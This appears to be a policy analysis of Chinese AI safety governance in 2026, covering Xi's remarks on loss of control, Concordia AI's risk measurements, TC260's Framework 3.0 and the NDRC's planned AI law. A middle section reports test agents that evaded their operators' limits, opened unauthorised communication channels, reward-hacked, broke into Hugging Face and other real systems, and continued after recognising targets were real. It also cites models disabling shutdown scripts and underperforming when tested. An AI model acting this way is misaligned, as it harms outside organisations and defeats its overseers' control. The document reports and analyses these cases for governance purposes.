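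The official summary of the April session did not mention loss of control, generative AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the session was struck by how little the message had changed when the technology had changed so much. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, is known for work on computer vision and pattern recognition, not language models. But Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on a Shanghai conference three months later records his warning that people could lose control of AI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It is unknown whether he had told the Politburo the same thing.

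Xi mentioned loss of control in his speech at the session on 30 January 2026, which dealt with "future industries" such as quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and robots with AI. The full text of the speech, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (2026), repeats the call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word. This time Xi added that these systems were for dealing in advance with new kinds of risk, such as 技术失控 (technology out of control), breaches of ethics and misuse of data.

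The passage applies to all the future industries, so it is weak evidence of worry about AI in particular. Its advantage over most other statements on the subject is that Xi was addressing the country's most senior officials and had no foreign audience to reassure.

The official summary omits it. CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), a bilingual version of the summary published by the state news agency Xinhua, has only "guard against related risks" at the corresponding point. It also names the lecturer, Yu Xiaohui, head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Two months earlier, CAICT had published a report that placed loss of control fairly low among AI risks.

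### Xi's speech in Shanghai and its translation

Xi gave the opening address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, his first time attending the event in person. In the official bilingual text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), one of his four main proposals is to build laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control". Near the end, he turned to the speed of technical progress and called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, calls this Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI.

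The Chinese sentence is a little stronger than the English one. In the Chinese, the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures against loss of control (失控). The official translation mentions the speed of AI's progress only as background and replaces "promptly" with "constantly", which suggests routine maintenance more than an effort to keep pace. Neither version describes the measures.

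失控 is also an everyday word, and it does not specify who loses control of what. It could mean that engineers can no longer stop a system, which is the sense used here, or that the authorities can no longer manage how a technology spreads. For party officials, the two meanings may be closely related. Sheehan and Singer describe the fear behind version 2.0 as AI escaping human, "and therefore the party's", control.

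Its counterpart 可控 (*kekong*, "controllable") is vaguer still. Chinese officials have used it for years in the slogan "safe, reliable and controllable", and Arcesati notes that it can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The slogan alone is therefore poor evidence of concern about loss of control. When Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, repeated it in an April 2025 essay, AI Safety in China took it as a possible sign of that concern, but it could equally have reflected concern about foreign technology.

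The word 安全 (*anquan*) is hard to translate because it means both safety and security. English speakers tend to use "AI safety" for accidents and systems that pursue the wrong aims, and "security" for protection against attackers or threats to the state. Translators had to choose between the two each time the word appeared in Xi's speech.

| Chinese phrase in the speech | What Xi was talking about | Official English |
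|---|---|---|
| 安全如何保障 | Algorithms that take part in decisions | "How to ensure security" |
| 确保安全可控 | The aim of the proposal on risk | "secure and controllable" |
| 发展和安全并重 | Giving development and 安全 equal weight in China | "safety and security" |
| 安全、可靠、可控 | What China's laws and ethics should achieve | "safe, secure and controllable" |

In the last row, the English text uses "secure" for 可靠, which means "reliable". A reader of the English text alone could conclude that Xi moved from security in the first half of the speech to safety in the second, but he used the same Chinese word throughout. A headline about China's new commitment to "AI safety" may also mislead, because it may be based on a rule about political content. The measure attached to the word is usually more informative than the word itself. For example, a duty to filter banned topics concerns the security of the state,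 while a duty to test whether operators can interrupt an agent concerns control.

Some specialists also see a clue in Xi's reference to "inherent and secondary" risks. Arcesati thinks "inherent" could refer to flaws in the design of models. Kristy Loke, a contributor to an Asia Society conference report, sees an overlap with Western concerns about AI whose aims diverge from human ones. But the phrase resembles the wording of the TC260 framework, which classes problems such as bias and poor explainability as inherent risks and AI that escapes human control as a derivative risk. If Xi's speechwriters were borrowing from the framework, loss of control would be a "secondary" risk.

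*President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), a summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, keeps the phrase about human control but, like the official summary in January, leaves out loss of control. The omission looks like ordinary shortening, since most of the closing passage around that sentence is missing too. Still, officials would probably have kept the sentence if they had considered it the main news of the speech.

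### Concordia AI's measurements

Two days after the speech, Concordia AI, the consultancy behind AI Safety in China, launched version 2.0 of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform at the same conference. The platform tests leading models from several countries and tracks the results over time, which gives Chinese officials a domestic source on whether the risk from frontier AI is growing. State media, including *People's Daily*, have covered it.

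The method dates from the first report, in 2025, which *10 key insights* summarises for an international audience. Concordia tested models from 15 developers, including the GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families, in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area it scores what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then combines the scores into a risk index. A very capable model can therefore have a low index if its safeguards are strong. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low indices in all four areas.

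*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that the highest index for loss of control rose 50% over the previous year, compared with 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. These figures track the highest index any model had reached so far, so one risky new model can raise it, and safer models released later cannot lower it. The 50% rise is a warning about the worst case and does not mean that the typical model became 50% more dangerous.

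Loss of control is also much harder to test than knowledge of chemistry. Concordia relies partly on an honesty test called MASK, which establishes what a model believes, then checks whether it contradicts itself under pressure. Honesty is a sensible stand-in because an agent that lies about its work is hard to supervise. But an honest model might still openly refuse to stop when told to, while one that lies to please a user may comply.

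Progress in these areas began to diverge in 2026. Concordia's report for the first quarter, published on 29 May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. If that is right, developers were getting better at making models refuse dangerous requests but were not making similar progress in keeping the models themselves under control. Refusing dangerous requests is closer to what Chinese regulation already requires of companies.

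In its more alarming update of 12 August, Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed what it called a key threshold. The headline finding covers risk indices in general, so it does not show a severalfold rise in loss-of-control risk. Concordia had also just moved to the new version of its platform, and any change in tests or scoring would make comparison with the May figures less certain. Even so, a large rise in the indices makes it harder to treat severe AI risks as a distant problem.

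### How seriously officials take it

Those who think the concern has reached China's top leaders rely mainly on the Shanghai speech. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, the Asia Society's conference report (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo calls Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking. A leading safety researcher joked to Triolo that they "could have been written by me". Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, noted that Chinese leaders used to mention safety near the end of a speech, in a list with other matters, but Xi gave it a prominent place in Shanghai. Xi had also given it more attention a few days earlier, at a national conference on science and technology.

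Lu attributes the timing to China's progress in AI. While Chinese models were well behind, officials saw the dangers of the most advanced systems as distant and thought it enough to regulate applications. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, Lu argues, officials recognise that a credible global leader has to engage with concerns that other countries share. Lu also suggests a self-interested motive, since Chinese companies want to sell AI abroad and their government benefits from sounding responsible. The same motive may lie behind much of the evidence in MIRI's memo, because Chinese officials made many of the statements at the United Nations, Davos and other international meetings.

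Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the same conference as Triolo, takes the opposite view in the same Asia Society report. He concludes that Chinese regulators remain focused on information security and on keeping AI output within the state's content rules. People close to the regulators told him that this was the working definition of "safety". By his account, Chinese laboratories treat safety as a matter of compliance, and few prioritize loss of control. He therefore expects foreign proposals about runaway AI to get little response in Beijing, and thinks cooperation against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI has better prospects.

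CAICT's November 2025 report partly supports this. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, CAICT ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. The newsletter lists loss of control over AGI as "medium-low priority" because, although the harm would be very severe, CAICT considered it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. It also observed that foreign safety tests tend to focus on dangerous capabilities and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws and values.

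CAICT already gives loss of control its highest severity rating, so the low priority depends on likelihood and maturity, both of which can change within months. CAICT made its assessment before the AI security incidents of summer 2026. Its method also has a drawback for this risk, because a government that waits until loss of control is likely may have too little time to prepare.

Graylin found regulators paying little attention to catastrophic misuse, but CAICT put considerable work into assessing cyberattack risks. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI and rated nine of them medium risk and two high risk. In one set of tests, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. CAICT invited companies to register for another round in 2026 that again included coding models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*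 (2026). Official concern therefore extends beyond content, at least in the industry ministry's part of the government.

Matt Sheehan of Carnegie, who follows Chinese standards work closely, gives perhaps the most convincing account in a May 2026 ChinaTalk interview, *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. When Sheehan asked people involved in version 2.0 what the new language on misuse and control meant, they said the subject was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about it. TC260's field had since gained a working group on AI safety standards under Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institution that both builds and tests advanced models. Sheehan also heard conflicting reports of how officials had reacted to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities caused alarm that spring. Some seemed shaken, while others saw it as one more cybersecurity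 problem.

On this account, both sides of the dispute can be right, but about different people. Xi can be worried about loss of control while provincial officials keep checking chatbots for banned content because their rules require it. Experts can also go much further than politicians. In November 2025 a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, proposed international emergency procedures for suspending dangerous AI experiments, but the official summaries of the conference's main sessions hardly mentioned AI.

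None of the five binding rules in force by July 2026 requires a developer to test whether a model resists its operators. According to Triolo, there is little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory can legally demand access to a company's model before release. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected Xi's speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. Such rules would be better evidence of official concern than another speech.

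Zhou Hui, who led the CASS draft law, goes further in an essay that AI Safety in China summarised in late 2025. Zhou argues that the State Council should have legal power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Unlike the circuit breakers in version 2.0, this power could apply before a system was finished. Zhou wants it added once China has a comprehensive AI law.

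## The AI security incidents and warnings of summer and autumn 2026

On 21 July 2026, four days after Xi's Shanghai speech, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that models it was testing had evaded their operators and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, then searched its own test records and found three more intrusions. Wang Ruomeng brought up the year's AI security incidents on 3 November.

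### OpenAI's models inside Hugging Face

The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, traces the incident to training runs in May and June. OpenAI was running its research models as agents on separate tasks, and for many of these it allowed neither internet access nor contact between agents. The agents got round both limits. They used an internal software service as an unauthorised message board.

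An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May. The leaders who handled an outage of the service in early July did not know about the message board, so they closed the security flaws they knew of, had the service rebuilt and let cybersecurity tests resume. By 8 July the agents had set up a second message board and regained internet access.

The test they were taking, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must attack software to obtain a hidden answer. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to measure the most its models could do. For 198 of the tasks, none of its models had ever produced a correct answer, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck began looking for answers on other companies' systems. Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face, took control of servers and obtained some private data.

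Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July. By then, agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events the next day.

Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, but it had to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials, and it reported the case to the police. In updates to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had also entered four accounts on four other services. OpenAI locked away the research model, delayed some training of its most advanced models, isolated its tests more strictly and used more computing power to monitor models' written reasoning.

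OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to four patterns: cheating, persisting on tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting other agents' goals. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during one of the research model's training runs. The training then reinforced it, which may have made the model more likely to cheat in the later tests.

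The agents gained nothing by continuing. Most already had the right answer, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, but the attack continued. A safety test that only measures whether a model can recognise a forbidden action would therefore have missed the problem.

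Whether this was loss of control depends on which part of the definition one applies. OpenAI failed to oversee the agents reliably for weeks, but its staff could stop the agents once they understood what was happening. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Its first statement described models "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. The August account is more worrying because it describes some agents that had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering access and information for the group.

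### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all such tests that day. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, the earliest in April, Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations.

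| Model | What it did | Reaction to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, entered one company's systems and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data | Recognised that the system was real, but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put harmful software online, which ran on 15 outside systems within about an hour, then entered a security company's systems | Considered that the internet might be real, then wrongly concluded that it was simulated |
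| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic attributes the intrusions mainly to the set-up of the tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open after a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that provides test environments. The models used basic methods, and Anthropic found no sign that any of them was pursuing a goal of its own. It considers the cases closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

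That explanation fits the third case well and the first less well. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it had reached a real company, but did not stop in any of them. In two, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic sees a hint that newer models behave better, but warns against drawing conclusions from three cases that were not a controlled comparison.

Besides halting cybersecurity tests, Anthropic may have temporarily halted AI training. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions the training halt, but an AI system wrote that summary, so it is weaker evidence than the company's own post.

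China's five binding AI rules would probably not have covered such tests in a Chinese laboratory, since the models were not serving the public. Anthropic's case also shows that rules for the whole life of an AI system would have to cover outside testing firms as well as developers.

### The Chinese model that helped investigate

Hugging Face's investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading commercial models. Their requests included large amounts of real attack material, and the providers' safeguards, unable to distinguish a defender from an attacker, blocked them. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (Fortune, 2026), on the company's own servers. They reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the usual days, without sending sensitive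 data outside the company.

The Hugging Face case is the most likely source of a remark Wang Ruomeng made on 3 November. Wang said that a large AI model developed in China had "not long ago" taken part in handling an international security emergency, with fairly good results. Caiwen's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026), a Chinese financial outlet's report of the remarks, does not identify the model or the emergency. The Hugging Face case fits the description and was widely reported, but the match is unconfirmed. The case was more than three months old when Wang spoke, and Wang may have meant a later one.

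If Wang meant GLM-5.2, the example is little evidence of help from China's government or companies. Hugging Face chose and ran the model, and its disclosure shows no involvement by Z.ai or Chinese officials. The model also did less than "handling" an emergency might suggest, since it helped investigators understand an intrusion that the company's monitoring had already found.

GLM-5.2 was useful partly because the investigators could run it themselves, so no outside provider could block their requests. Attackers can also run it this way. Z.ai faced the same problem again in August with GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a benefit to defenders and offered to scan open-source software for flaws. The company also acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model after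 its parameters became public. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, according to Concordia AI.

### Warnings from the regulator and the security minister

ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), an article that the Chinese news site published on the day of Wang's announcement, points to the American incidents to explain why China was acting then. The dates support a weaker claim. The State Council had promised to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation in May, and Xi's remark about loss of control came before OpenAI disclosed its role. The incidents may have made the work more urgent or changed its content, but they did not start it.

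Chinese warnings became more specific in September. By the 10th, Concordia AI was reporting that the CAC had flagged loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. The second usually refers to the danger that someone will use a model to help create or spread a disease. Most CAC rules instead cover public content and services. The warning created no duty for companies, but the CAC would probably write many of the detailed rules under a new law.

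Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, made a broader appeal in a magazine that the CAC publishes. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarised the article on 16 September. Chen wanted China to quickly set up a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, with closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews and a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning. Chen also called for faster progress on specific laws covering AI research, development, application and oversight.

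Chen, the security minister, warned in his article that hostile groups use generative AI to spread political rumours cheaply, that foreign intelligence agencies use it to collect data, and that it helps attackers find weaknesses in computer systems faster. He also worried about Chinese users entering sensitive information into foreign AI products. By his count, more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June.

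Almost every threat in China Daily's summary comes from people or states, and none involves an AI system escaping its operators' control. Chen's article is therefore good evidence that the security ministry wanted AI legislation, but not that fear of losing control of AI was the reason. A law based on Chen's list might require security reviews of foreign products and stronger data protection without requiring developers to test whether their agents obey an order to stop.

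### Framework 3.0

TC260 published the third version of its safety framework on 14 September, at the opening of the annual cybersecurity week. The CAC again guided the work. Its data and technology centre and the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies helped draft the framework, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

The clearest addition in version 3.0 is on agents. It has separate sections on agents and on embodied AI (AI in robots, vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world). Wen Yuheng, a specialist in AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained why in a state television interview reproduced in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen said that models have moved since late 2025 from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so an agent's actions online can now have effects offline.

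TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides the risks of agents into four groups: misuse of identities and permissions, faulty reasoning and planning, compromised tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. Its appendix on managing these risks is nine pages long in Chinese, longer than the other two appendices combined. For embodied AI, the framework lists risks such as robots misreading their surroundings and injuring people, and a fault in one machine spreading through a group.

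TC260 also describes the summer's events in the text, without naming companies. A box on unexpected autonomous behaviour describes models that broke out of isolation to improve their test scores and entered real outside systems, which closely matches the OpenAI case. The same box covers models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, and others that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. TC260 concludes that such behaviour raises new problems for controlling and interrupting AI and for trusting safety test results.

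Laboratories can test for these behaviours much more easily than for the self-awareness mentioned in version 1.0. TC260 also classes unauthorised behaviour as an inherent risk of models, alongside false outputs and weak safeguards, but still lists the wider possibility of AI escaping human control as a derivative risk. A developer that follows the framework would therefore have to check the model itself for early signs of loss of control, even if the developer considered the extreme scenario unlikely.

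TC260 goes further in its preface, describing AI as already showing signs of recursive self-improvement. It calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control. On catastrophic risks, however, it promises only to study guidelines that countries could agree on. One of its five principles is to prevent loss of control through the same combination of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response that Xi proposed in Shanghai.

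Version 3.0 criticises both open and closed models. Other people can remove the safeguards from open-source models, and the developer cannot repair every copy. The developer of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, outsiders struggle to check them, and they may not distinguish well between situations. Hugging Face had made almost the same complaint about commercial models in July, though TC260 does not refer to it.

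Some of what state media presented as progress was already in version 2.0. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) emphasises risk grading and safety measures across the whole process, from data to supply chains. Version 3.0 develops both ideas. Under it, companies should build safety into design, development, launch, operation and withdrawal. This list starts at an earlier stage than the one in the rules on human-like services.

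Li Yangchun, an official at the cyberspace academy quoted by 央广网, describes how checks might work in three layers, with companies assessing themselves, third parties verifying the results and regulators carrying out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technology centre also quoted by 央广网, says China urgently needs regular, professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. A law could require such tests within a year or two, but it could not by itself supply the people and tools to carry them out.

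The framework remains voluntary, but Wen expects regulators to judge companies by it, which would give it some force in practice. Companies could also gain customers' trust by following it. Neither incentive is strong for a model that a company uses only internally, since customers never see the model and regulators may not know it exists.

### The Xi–Trump summit

On 21 September, a week after the framework came out, the UN's independent scientific panel on AI reviewed the OpenAI case in its first thematic brief. A local broadcaster in Shandong covered the brief in 青州广电's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* ("As AI 'Crosses the Line', How Can Countries Hold It Together?", 2026), so interest in the incident had evidently spread well beyond specialists in Beijing.

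China and the United States had been preparing to discuss such risks since May, when they launched a dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent indicated then that talks could start in four to eight weeks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The newsletter also summarised an analysis arguing that only these two countries had the resources and influence to lead the world towards effective rules. The analysis warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and other crises, and cited Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of how fast capabilities were advancing.

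Xi and US President Donald Trump met in late September. According to ifeng, they reached eight points of agreement, including one to establish an AI dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which is a weaker commitment than a duty to report them. ifeng did not specify what counts as an incident, which agencies would use the channel or how quickly they would have to act.

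Even a good channel would depend on what companies know and tell their governments. OpenAI took about a week to notice that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic discovered its April intrusion in July. Neither government could have warned the other in time unless the company had found the problem sooner. The channel would be most useful after a company discovers an intrusion, for example to assure the other side that the attack came from a runaway test rather than a hostile state.

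Some Americans wanted the talks to go further. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments to use their September dialogue to explore "pacing the frontier". The phrase broadly means that the most advanced AI should develop no faster than people can keep it under control. OpenAI had written in August of "pacing capabilities when needed". ifeng's account of the summit mentions no such commitment.

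Beijing's published positions suggest that it would have been reluctant to accept a slowdown, though whether it explicitly rejected one is unconfirmed. Even in Framework 3.0, a safety document, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority". Chen Yixin complained that foreign restrictions on technology were holding back innovation, and opposed "technological barriers". Chinese officials might also suspect that a slowdown would preserve the American lead.

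The two countries had more common ground on safety itself. According to an essay published by Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, they are beginning to agree on its importance. The essay cites public comments on AGI by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie, who both stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment. A government can support both, and share information about incidents, without asking its companies to slow down.

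## What the NDRC announced on 3 November 2026

Wang Ruomeng outlined the planned AI rules at a press conference on "new growth drivers", the first in an NDRC series on the 15th Five-Year Plan. The commission's notice, *国家发展改革委举行奋进“十五五”系列新闻发布会* (NDRC, 2026), lists Wang among four officials who took questions on the marine economy, new industries, data and AI. More than 60 journalists attended.

Wang is a deputy head of department, well below a minister. Officials at that level usually explain policy rather than make it, and much of what Wang said about legislation repeats the State Council's May 2026 plan. Later events in the series will cover other themes, including a "solid security base", according to *中国经济的新动能不在“产业清单”* (付, 2026), a commentary in a Chinese business newspaper. The NDRC therefore presented AI legislation as part of its growth policy, though perhaps only because Wang's department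 deals with high technology.

Most Chinese outlets gave the planned law little coverage. Xinhua's *国家发展改革委新闻发布会聚焦培育壮大新动能* (2026) put AI applications and the marine economy in its headline and mentioned the law in part of one sentence. Beijing News did not mention the law in *“十五五”期间如何培育壮大新动能* (张, 2026), although it quoted Wang on safety and open source. Caixin focused on the law in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (覃, 2026).

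Outlets quoted different parts of Wang's answers. The ifeng article, which relays a Bloomberg report, mentions periodic review, transition periods, compliance guidance and a domestic duty to disclose risks, but the accounts by Xinhua, Caixin, Beijing News and the state radio site 央广网 do not. Wang may well have said all of this, since reporters had to choose from a long event, but the exact Chinese wording of these four items is less certain than that of the rest.

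### The measures and their probable form

The second column of the table is an inference from the wording, because the reports rarely specify what kind of document would contain a measure.

| Planned measure | Probable form | What the reports leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational and comprehensive AI legislation | Law | Title, date, regulator, penalties |
| Legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and key uses | Several laws or regulations | How many, and which uses count as key |
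| Lifecycle safety standards | National standards | Whether they are mandatory, and for which systems |
| Ethical norms | Ministry measure or guidance | What happens to a company that ignores them |
| Periodic review and revision | Clause in a law, or administrative practice | How often, and by whom |
| Transition periods and compliance guidance | Clause in a law, plus ministry guidance | Length, and treatment of existing models |
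| Sector sandboxes | Pilot schemes | Sectors and conditions of entry |
| Disclosure of risks, incidents and vulnerabilities | Law or ministry measure | Who must be told, and how soon |
| Monitoring of jobs | Policy | What to measure, and who qualifies for help |
| Openness and open source | Policy | How safety standards would apply to open-weight models |
| International cooperation | Policy and agreements | Procedures and partners |

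In Caixin's report, which has the fullest wording on legislation, Wang said that China would sum up its experience of governing AI and speed up 基础性综合性立法 ("foundational and comprehensive legislation"), giving AI law its "four beams and eight pillars", a Chinese expression for the main structure of a building. In May, the State Council had promised only "comprehensive" legislation. The word "foundational" suggests a law on which other rules would rest, as in the Nanjing scholars' draft, and makes it harder for the government to fulfil the promise by amending a few existing statutes.

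立法 means legislation or lawmaking in general, and Wang did not use the title "Artificial Intelligence Law" in the quoted remarks. In Xinhua's version, the only time frame is the five-year plan, so a law passed as late as the end of 2030 would fit it, even though the government says it is speeding up the work. Wang's promise was still firmer than the justice minister's in March, which Caixin quotes as being to speed up the study of AI legislation.

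The second part of the plan is a group of separate laws or regulations. Wang listed their subjects as data, computing power, algorithms and key uses of AI. The State Council's list in May also included property rights, cybersecurity and supply chains. Wang's list ends with "and so on", so the plan may still cover these subjects.

Xinhua also reported that the government wants its departments to coordinate better and recognise one another's regulatory results, which other accounts omitted. If one regulator had already tested a medical chatbot's security, for example, the health authorities might accept that result instead of repeating the test. This would address the complaint about duplicate compliance work that the Zhejiang scholars tried to resolve in their draft. It would also make the first test more important, because a mistake in it could affect several approvals.

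### Standards and ethical norms

Wang promised safety standards but did not say whether they would be mandatory or recommended. TC260 would be the natural body to write them, given its work on the safety frameworks.

Standards could arrive well before the law because they do not have to pass through the legislature. China also has many standards bodies at work. Three weeks after Wang spoke, Sun Wei of the State Administration for Market Regulation said that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 29 cover common subjects such as data governance, security and trustworthiness, and 49 cover uses in particular sectors. International standards do not bind Chinese companies by themselves, and the total does not show how strict the standards are.

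Courts could give even voluntary standards some weight. In autumn 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion under which a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if it is at fault. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) adds that, according to the official commentary, greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users. A judge deciding whether a developer was careful enough could consider whether it followed a recognised safety standard, though such a case would normally begin only after someone had been harmed.

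The ethical norms are vaguer. China's April 2026 measures on ethics review already require committees to examine certain projects. New norms might give those committees criteria for judging them, or might only restate general principles.

### Review and transition periods

According to ifeng, government departments will regularly assess how the rules are working and promptly revise outdated provisions. Such reviews are needed because the 2023 generative AI measures are still titled "interim" more than three years after they took effect, and they were written with chatbots in mind more than agents.

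How quickly officials can revise a rule depends on its rank. A ministry can amend its own measures and a standards committee can update a standard, but an amendment to a law must go through the NPC Standing Committee, which typically takes months. A government that wants frequent revision therefore has a reason to keep the law short and put technical requirements, such as the tests for a powerful model, into standards. But companies and ministries can then weaken those requirements with less public attention.

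ifeng presents transition periods and compliance guidance as ways to reduce the burden on AI companies. The simplest transition period would give companies time to adapt between a law's publication and the date it takes effect. Another kind would exempt models already in use, either for a fixed time or until their next major update.

Whether the law exempts existing models matters because some duties are hard to meet once a model has been trained. A company can write an emergency plan for an old model in a few weeks, but it cannot easily reconstruct missing training records or repeat a safety check from an earlier stage of training. If lawmakers exempted existing models without a time limit, companies could keep old systems in service to avoid the new duties. With no exemption, more than a thousand filed services might need new paperwork at once.

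Guidance would help only if it came early enough. The 2025 labelling standard took effect on the same day as the duty it explained. Companies that must change how they train a model would probably need guidance sooner than those that only have to add a label.

### Jobs, rights and mental health

央广网's *“十五五”培育壮大新动能 政策发力点进一步明晰* (2026) gives the fullest account of the social measures. Wang promised to monitor job losses more closely, give early warning of them, and make social security better suited to changes in how people work. The state would provide basic protection open to everyone. It would also add new occupations, such as model trainer and data labeller, to the national classification of jobs.

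These are policy promises, and most are not new. The Communist Party's Central Committee called for better assessment of effects on employment in October 2025, and the labour ministry announced in January 2026 that it would issue documents on AI's effects on jobs, according to *Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments*. Ma Yide, the delegate in the title, proposed a formal system for these assessments. Wang's promise of monitoring is weaker, because officials could monitor job losses without requiring companies to assess the effects on jobs before they automate.

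The NDRC's interest in the subject also predates the announcement. In September 2025 Shan Zhiguang, a researcher at a think tank affiliated with the commission, warned that mass layoffs from AI could lead to social unrest. Bloomberg's *China Must Prevent Mass Job Cuts From AI, Policy Adviser Says* (2025) reports that Shan mentioned a "robot tax", which would pass some of companies' gains from AI to disadvantaged workers. The accounts of Wang's remarks include neither such a tax nor any other source of money for the promised protection.

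央广网 also reported promises to trace the misuse of AI, punish crimes committed with it, and protect children and the elderly from harms such as deepfakes and privacy leaks. Wang spoke of protecting mental health by preventing addiction and emotional dependence. The rules on human-like services already address much of this, so new legislation might extend those duties to other products or give them a higher legal rank.

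### Openness and international cooperation

Wang said that China would keep to open source and openness, Beijing News reported. This continues an action plan on AI cooperation that the NDRC and other departments released on 17 July. Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) lists open-source sharing, access to computing power, joint rules and standards, and safety governance among the plan's eight initiatives. The 3 November reports do not cover how officials would reconcile open source with control over the whole life of a model.

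On the international side, Xinhua reported that 38 countries have joined the World AI Cooperation Organization as founding members and that China is now trying to get it up and running. *人工智能月刊* (植德, 2026), a law firm's monthly digest, notes that the founding agreement had a signing ceremony in Shanghai in July. Wang wanted countries to coordinate their regulatory frameworks, study safety standards together, and cooperate on reporting vulnerabilities, warning of risks and responding to emergencies. These are diplomatic aims and would not by themselves require a Chinese company to report anything.

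### What "lifecycle" would have to cover

Wang said that China would build safety into the research and development (研发), application and governance of AI. The reference to research and development is the clearest sign that the plan covers AI before its release. But Wang presented the commitment as a general principle and named no duties for laboratories.

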